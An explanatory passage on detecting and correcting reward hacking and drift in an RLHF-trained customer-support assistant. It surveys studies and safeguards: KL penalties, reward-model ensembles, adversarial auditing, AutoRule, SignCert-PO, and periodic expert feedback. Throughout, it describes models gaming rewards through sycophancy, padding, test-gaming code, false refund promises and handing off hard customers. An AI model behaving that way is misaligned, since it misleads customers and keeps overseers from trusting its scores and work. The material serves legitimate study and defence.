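Jackson and colleagues write about reward signals but never say they trained a reward model to predict them. Both exploits came from the rules that turned users' actions into rewards, so a more accurate reward model would not have prevented either. The shop could easily make a similar mistake, for example by leaving out every conversation that the assistant passes to a human agent, on the grounds that the agent wrote the final reply. The assistant could then avoid low scores by passing on every difficult customer.

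### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats receives a higher score. Real users will object because they have work to do, so each attempt to cheat becomes something like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

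That last statement is true by definition, but the reward may still fail to capture what users want, as it did in both of Cursor's examples. Users presumably disliked broken tool calls, but that could not affect the training while Cursor was discarding those examples. With the clarifying questions, the team credits its own monitoring and doesn't mention complaints. Users' behaviour provided the evidence, but someone had to choose to track how often Composer made edits, which was not the reward.

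The GPT-4o update is a harder case for the argument, because users in the A/B test liked the version that OpenAI soon withdrew. Users did help expose its sycophancy soon after the full release, but by then the update had reached everyone, and OpenAI was looking at more than the averages that had favoured it. The small A/B test may have had too few users to reveal the problem, or it may have measured the wrong things. OpenAI's account mainly supports the second explanation, because OpenAI says the A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

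The two products also give users different chances to notice a failure. A programmer whose assistant makes no edit can see at once that the code hasn't changed. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and is told the idea is brilliant may be pleased with the answer for weeks. Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for failures that users notice and dislike before the reward is calculated, and least convincing for replies that please people at first and harm them later.

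The shop's assistant can fail in both ways. If it starts asking three questions before answering, customers will complain in the same conversation. If it promises refunds in two days when the policy is ten, customers will click thumbs-up and complain the following week. If the shop released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, it would have trained the assistant on those thumbs-ups more than 30 times before the first complaint arrived.

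## How can drift be detected and corrected?

The shop can't detect drift from the reward model's scores alone, so it has to compare them with fresh verdicts from the head of support on the assistant's current replies. Developers can pick customers' messages at random, show her two draft replies to each without the scores, and count how often she and the reward model prefer the same draft.

### How many labels a check needs

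Suppose she and the reward model agreed on 85% of pairs in spring, and the shop wants to be able to detect a fall to 75% by autumn. The number of pairs she has to judge in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two agreement rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The result is 7.84 × 0.315 / 0.01, or about 250.

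| Fall in agreement | Pairs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 85% to 65% | 70 |
| 85% to 75% | 250 |
| 85% to 80% | 900 |

At two minutes a pair, 250 pairs would take her a little over eight hours. With only 40 pairs in each period, the shop would have about a 20% chance of detecting the ten-point fall. If she judges 500 pairs before the reward model goes into service, she will need fewer than 200 in each later period.

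Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Even if nothing changed all year, twelve monthly tests could produce at least one up to 46% of the time. The shop should therefore check a surprising result on new pairs before retraining anything.

If agreement really has fallen, either the conversations or her standard may have changed. She can find out which by judging some of the spring pairs again without seeing her earlier choices. The reward model's scores on those pairs are the same as before, so if she now disagrees with it more often on them too, her standard has probably changed. Otherwise, the new messages or replies are the more likely cause.

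### Finding faults sooner

A random sample measures the average well, but it is a slow way to find a rare fault. If 2% of replies contain a new one, such as a promise of a follow-up email that never comes, 50 random replies have a 36% chance of containing none. Developers can find such faults sooner by also looking at three kinds of reply:

- **High scores.** Overrated replies collect here, so developers should look for replies that score far above other drafts for the same message. Nie and colleagues found that comparing scores across different prompts is unreliable, because the scores often reflect length or the number of turns.
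- **Disagreements.** The judge may fail a reply that the reward model scores highly, or a customer may complain about it.
- **New topics.** When the shop starts selling sofas, the head of support should read replies about sofas before they are common enough to affect the average.

She still needs the random sample. Suppose she agrees with the reward model on 85% of 250 random pairs and on 60% of 150 pairs that developers chose because they looked suspicious. Over all 400 pairs she agrees on 76%, which looks like a serious fall from 85% even though nothing has changed. The shop should use only the random pairs to track average agreement.

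Repairing an evaluator with suspicious cases may also work no better than using random ones. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, wrote judging prompts from small sets of expert-graded examples. They selected examples at random, where the judge's repeated grades varied most, or where its grades differed most from the expert's. All three methods gave about the same agreement with the expert. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same examples than between the averages for the three methods.

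### Counting length, emojis and stock phrases

A program can detect some changes without expert labels. Nie and colleagues keep a list of stylistic features, such as response length, the number of emojis, and whether a response contains a phrase like "I feel like". They measure these features in the responses the reward model accepts and rejects as training examples, and in the chat model's output after each stage of training. If a feature suddenly becomes common, they can see which stage introduced it. They add new features to the list as the model changes.

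Average response length stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens over 15 versions, but the model overused some phrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of responses, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the training examples and from the conversations used in reinforcement learning, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. They also used length to find prompts that made the model repeat itself endlessly. After they penalised very long responses and changed how the model learned when to stop, these loops became 57.8% less common.

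The shop could use a program to count stock apologies, questions to the customer, and conversations passed to a human agent. At 1,000 replies a day, if the share containing "We apologise for any inconvenience" rose from 4% to 5%, the change would be clear within a week, because the program checks every reply. But it can detect changes only in what someone has thought to count, and the counts don't show whether a change is bad.

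### Handing over from the judge

The reward model should take over from the prompted judge in stages that the shop can reverse. The order below is based on engineering caution, not an experimental result.

1. For a month, both evaluators score every live reply, but the shop acts only on the judge's verdicts.
2. The head of support reads about 100 replies on which the evaluators disagree, without knowing which evaluator gave which verdict. She also reads a random sample on which they agree.
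3. If the reward model does better, it chooses between two or three drafts for a small share of customers. Nie and colleagues typically give a new version of their chat model 10% of traffic for a week, and compare it with the current version on another 10%.
4. Developers use the reward model to train a copy of the assistant for a few hundred steps, with regular pauses for the head of support to mark its replies.
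5. The trained copy goes through its own live test before it replaces the assistant.

She has to read cases where the old judge and the reward model agree, because the judge is a weak check on a model trained from its labels. Suppose the judge passes 30 of 100 bad replies. An unrelated evaluator that also passed 30% would pass only about nine of those 30, so comparing the two would expose most of the judge's mistakes. A reward model that has learned the judge's mistakes might pass 27 of the 30, and only three would show up as disagreements. If the shop then trains its assistant on this reward model, the assistant will produce more replies that both evaluators overrate, and the judge will score them as an improvement.

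Developers should write down a stopping rule before training starts, when nobody has a rising score to defend. For example, the head of support could mark 100 replies before training and another 100 every 50 steps, and training would stop if the number of passes fell by five or more. This rule would catch a true fall in the pass rate from 85% to 75% about 84% of the time. It would also stop training at about 19% of checkpoints where quality had not changed, but a needless pause does much less harm than a damaged assistant. Meta's 65% ceiling on win rates takes less work, but it relies on reward models that may share the fault.

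Developers should save a copy of the assistant, with the matching reward model and judge's prompt, so that they can restore it if the assistant drifts. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse once it had happened, so further training is a poor substitute for restoring an earlier version. Developers should practise restoring the saved copy before they need it, since even OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o.

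### KL penalties and early stopping

Researchers have proposed many ways to make the training itself safer. Nearly all the evidence for them comes from simulations, in which a larger model or an automatic test takes the place of people.

With a KL penalty, the calculation is:

reward used in training = reward model's score − β × KL divergence

A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise text and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 15.7% of the time. With β at 0.01, quality peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, and the final win rate was only 21.0%. With β at 0.001, quality collapsed.

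*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several safeguards on three known faults: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), padding a response, and writing code that passes visible tests without solving the problem. The results here are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code that games the tests |
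|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| No safeguard | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adversarially trained reward model | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty reduced all three faults but also limited useful changes. In the sycophancy test, training raised the policy's helpfulness from 44.8 to 79.2 without a safeguard, but only to 70.1 with the penalty.

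Early stopping ends training near the peak in quality, if developers can find it. In a simulation, developers can use the gold model to locate it. The shop would instead have to ask its expert in every run. Ye and Benton saw quality begin to fall within a few hundred steps, but the point varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a step limit copied from an earlier run may be too late.

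### Several reward models

An ensemble of reward models can help when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three models score a page of empty sympathy at 9, 3 and 4. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average, removes most of the unearned reward. But if all three learned from the same labels to score stock apologies highly, their scores for one might be 9, 8 and 9, and the ensemble would still give it a high reward.

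*Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles using human preference labels and found that they did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used an ensemble of language models to evaluate answers to school mathematics problems. The rewards became smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) correlated two reward models' disagreement about each response with a gold model's score. For ordinary responses, the correlation was only −0.05, so penalising disagreement would mostly add noise. For responses designed to fool one of the two models, it was −0.70.

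This may help explain why Ono and colleagues got mixed results from an ensemble of three. It did better than ordinary training in both tests on general instructions but worse in all four on summarising. With the smallest policy, its final win rate was 6.1%, lower than before training. They had used smaller reward models to keep the ensemble's total size comparable, but larger ones did not improve this result. A shop could still use an ensemble to find replies for its expert to read, since strong disagreement is more informative than weak disagreement.

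### Separate rewards and explicit rules

Another approach is to score requirements separately. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes two earlier examples. DeepMind trained a separate reward model on raters' reports of rules broken by its assistant Sparrow, and Sparrow then broke fewer rules. OpenAI divided its safety rules into simple statements and fitted a formula that combined them into a reward.

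Separate scores make a conflict visible, but adding them together can hide it. Suppose the shop gives tone a weight of 0.7 and compliance with its refund policy a weight of 0.3. A charming reply that promises a refund too soon scores 2 for tone and −1 for compliance, for a weighted total of 1.1. A plain, correct reply scores 1 for each, for a total of 1.0, so it ranks lower. In Meta's experiment with Love reactions, unsafe replies became more common despite a separate safety reward. For rules that allow no exceptions, the shop should give any violation a low total score regardless of tone.

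Wang and Xiong's own method, AutoRule, extracts rules from preference pairs. They gave 256 pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and had it reason about why the preferred response was better. The model then turned its reasoning into rules and merged duplicates, which left 1% to 2% of the original number of rules. During training, an 8-billion-parameter model checked whether each response satisfied each rule. Wang and Xiong rescaled the share of rules satisfied and added it to an ordinary reward model's score.

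The policy trained with AutoRule's rules beat GPT-4 Turbo 21.6% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that adjusts for response length, compared with 16.8% for the best policy trained without the rules. When Wang and Xiong trained for two passes through the data, quality began to fall after 52 steps with ordinary training but held steady with AutoRule. Choosing the training settings more carefully also prevented the decline on familiar prompts, but AutoRule stayed about five points ahead on AlpacaEval.

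The rules may explain less of the improvement than these results suggest. The checking model also had instructions to reward only concise responses. Without that instruction and the rescaling, the win rate on AlpacaEval was 14.5%, slightly below the 15.1% for ordinary training. GPT-4 models judged the results, and the comparisons of quality during training used only 128 prompts. AutoRule also gives every rule equal weight, so a false refund promise would lower a reply's score no more than a clumsy sentence would.

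### Attacking the reward model before using it

Developers can look for a reward model's weaknesses before the policy learns to exploit them. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better, and trained a new reward model. They then repeated the attack and retraining. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

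They also attacked three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated responses without punctuation. Four people checked 50 attacks on each model and confirmed between 79% and 100% of them.

Training the reward model adversarially let an 8-billion-parameter policy keep improving for two to three times as many steps before its quality fell. But the policy's best quality rose only slightly in the simulated test, so the main benefit was more time to stop training before the decline. People checked the attacks, but other models judged the trained policies. The method took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. On RewardBench, the adversarially trained reward model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%, so a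 standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the difference in robustness.

Beigi and colleagues keep a detector running during training. First, one model learns to exploit a fixed reward model while a small classifier, the auditor, learns to recognise the exploits. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activity, which contains information that the final score leaves out. When the real policy trains, its reward is:

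reward used in training = reward model's score × (auditor's probability that the response is genuine)^γ

In the sycophancy test, γ was 2. On average, the auditor gave genuine high-scoring responses a probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. A genuine response with a score of 9 would therefore keep about 7.1 points, while an exploit with the same score would keep 0.4. (The shop would first have to make all its scores positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number raises it.)

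This method reduced the faults in the table more than any other safeguard listed, and helpfulness was 78.6, close to the 79.2 without a safeguard. Part of the improvement comes from the attacks alone, since retraining the reward model on them without an auditor brought sycophancy down to 43.1% and test-gaming to 32.3%.

The auditor works best on faults similar to those it was trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected padding fairly well, and vice versa. When either the training or the test involved code, accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. An auditor trained on stock apologies might therefore miss false refund promises. Beigi and colleagues tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mostly with automatic measures. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a live product.

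### Discounting scores that could easily change sign

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model and its data unchanged. In their form of reinforcement learning, a policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a tiny change in the reward model would reverse the advantage's sign, the score is weak evidence for making the response either more or less likely.

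For a reward model with a simple output layer, the smallest change to that layer that would reverse the sign is:

Δ = size of the advantage / distance of the response from the group's average

SignCert-PO measures the distance between the reward model's internal representations of the responses, then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. With ε at 0.2, a response with an advantage of 2 and a distance of 4 has a Δ of 2/4 = 0.5 and keeps 60% of its influence. A response with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 5 has a Δ of 0.5/5 = 0.1, so its multiplier is −1 and training pushes in the opposite direction.

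SignCert-PO reached 60.0% in the summarising test where ordinary training ended at 21.0%. It beat ordinary training in five of six settings, by 1 to 39 points, and did slightly worse in the sixth. It added almost nothing to the running time. But it still needed a KL penalty, and quality collapsed when the penalty's weight, β, was 0.001. Ono and colleagues also tuned each method using the gold model's win rate, which a shop could do only by having its expert judge many trial runs. Even their smallest set of labels had 116,000 pairs.

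SignCert-PO is least useful for a mistake that the reward model has learned firmly. If the model learned from thousands of labels to prefer stock apologies, a small change in its weights won't reverse that preference. An ensemble trained on the same labels would have the same problem, and an attack that looks for disagreement between reward models could miss the mistake. To correct it, the shop needs information from someone who doesn't make the same mistake.

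### Stopping to ask the expert

Ye and Benton alternate between training and expert feedback. The policy trains against a cheap evaluator, the proxy, until the quality of the policy's responses starts to fall. Developers then pause training, collect written feedback on its current responses, update the proxy and resume. In one version, they check 100 responses with the expert every 50 steps and revise the proxy's prompt if the average score has dropped by more than one standard deviation. In another, they fine-tune the proxy on the expert's feedback at fixed intervals.

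A strong model stood in for the human expert in both tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on around 100,000 expert scores, which raised quality by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows what share of that gain each method achieved with fewer expert scores.

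| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt with a rubric, revised after each stop | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 graded responses, then 1,500 more at each update | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned on larger sets | 100% | 100% |

Revising the rubric helped with stories the first time, but later revisions added little. With research plans, the rubric did no better than the original prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better, and the expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. A scalar proxy trained only on the scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuned version.

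The shop could have the same problem, since its cheap reward model also returns a single number. The shop could still use the model to choose among a few drafts, but it should keep training runs short or train an evaluator that writes out its reasons. At two minutes a reply, however, writing feedback on the first 3,000 replies would take the head of support 100 hours. She would also get tired and change her mind in ways that a model standing in for her might not.

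Ye and Benton also used scores from the expert model, Claude Opus, to judge which method had succeeded, so a policy that misled the model would have looked better than it was. They ran each method only once or twice and tested only two tasks, so the large gap between fine-tuning and prompt revision is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### When the shop changes its rules

Some corrections are needed because the shop has changed what it wants, as it did in July with its refund rule for damaged items. Developers can change one rule in a prompted judge and test the change on the expert's examples the same day.

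Developers can correct a reward model's old labels by giving the judge the new rule and having it relabel the 600 pairs about damaged items. Judging each pair twice, once in each order, would cost $3.60 at 0.3 cents a call. The head of support should then check a random 50 of the new labels. Even if she finds no mistakes, up to about 7% of the 600 could be wrong. The developers then retrain the reward model and test it again, including on topics that the change should not affect. Until the reward model passes, the judge should score conversations about damaged items.

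Editing a rule works best when the shop can say exactly what has changed. Retraining is more useful when the expert's preferences have shifted in ways she can't easily describe, or when the assistant has learned to exploit the evaluator. Ye and Benton's results support retraining in the second case, because fine-tuning kept working after rubric revisions stopped helping, but Ye and Benton didn't test a change in the expert's preferences.

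A shop whose policies change often could keep refund rules in a separate, explicit part of the reward and use the reward model only for tone. It could then handle the July change by editing one rule, without retraining the model, provided the labellers had judged the pairs on tone alone and hadn't marked replies down for getting the old refund policy wrong.
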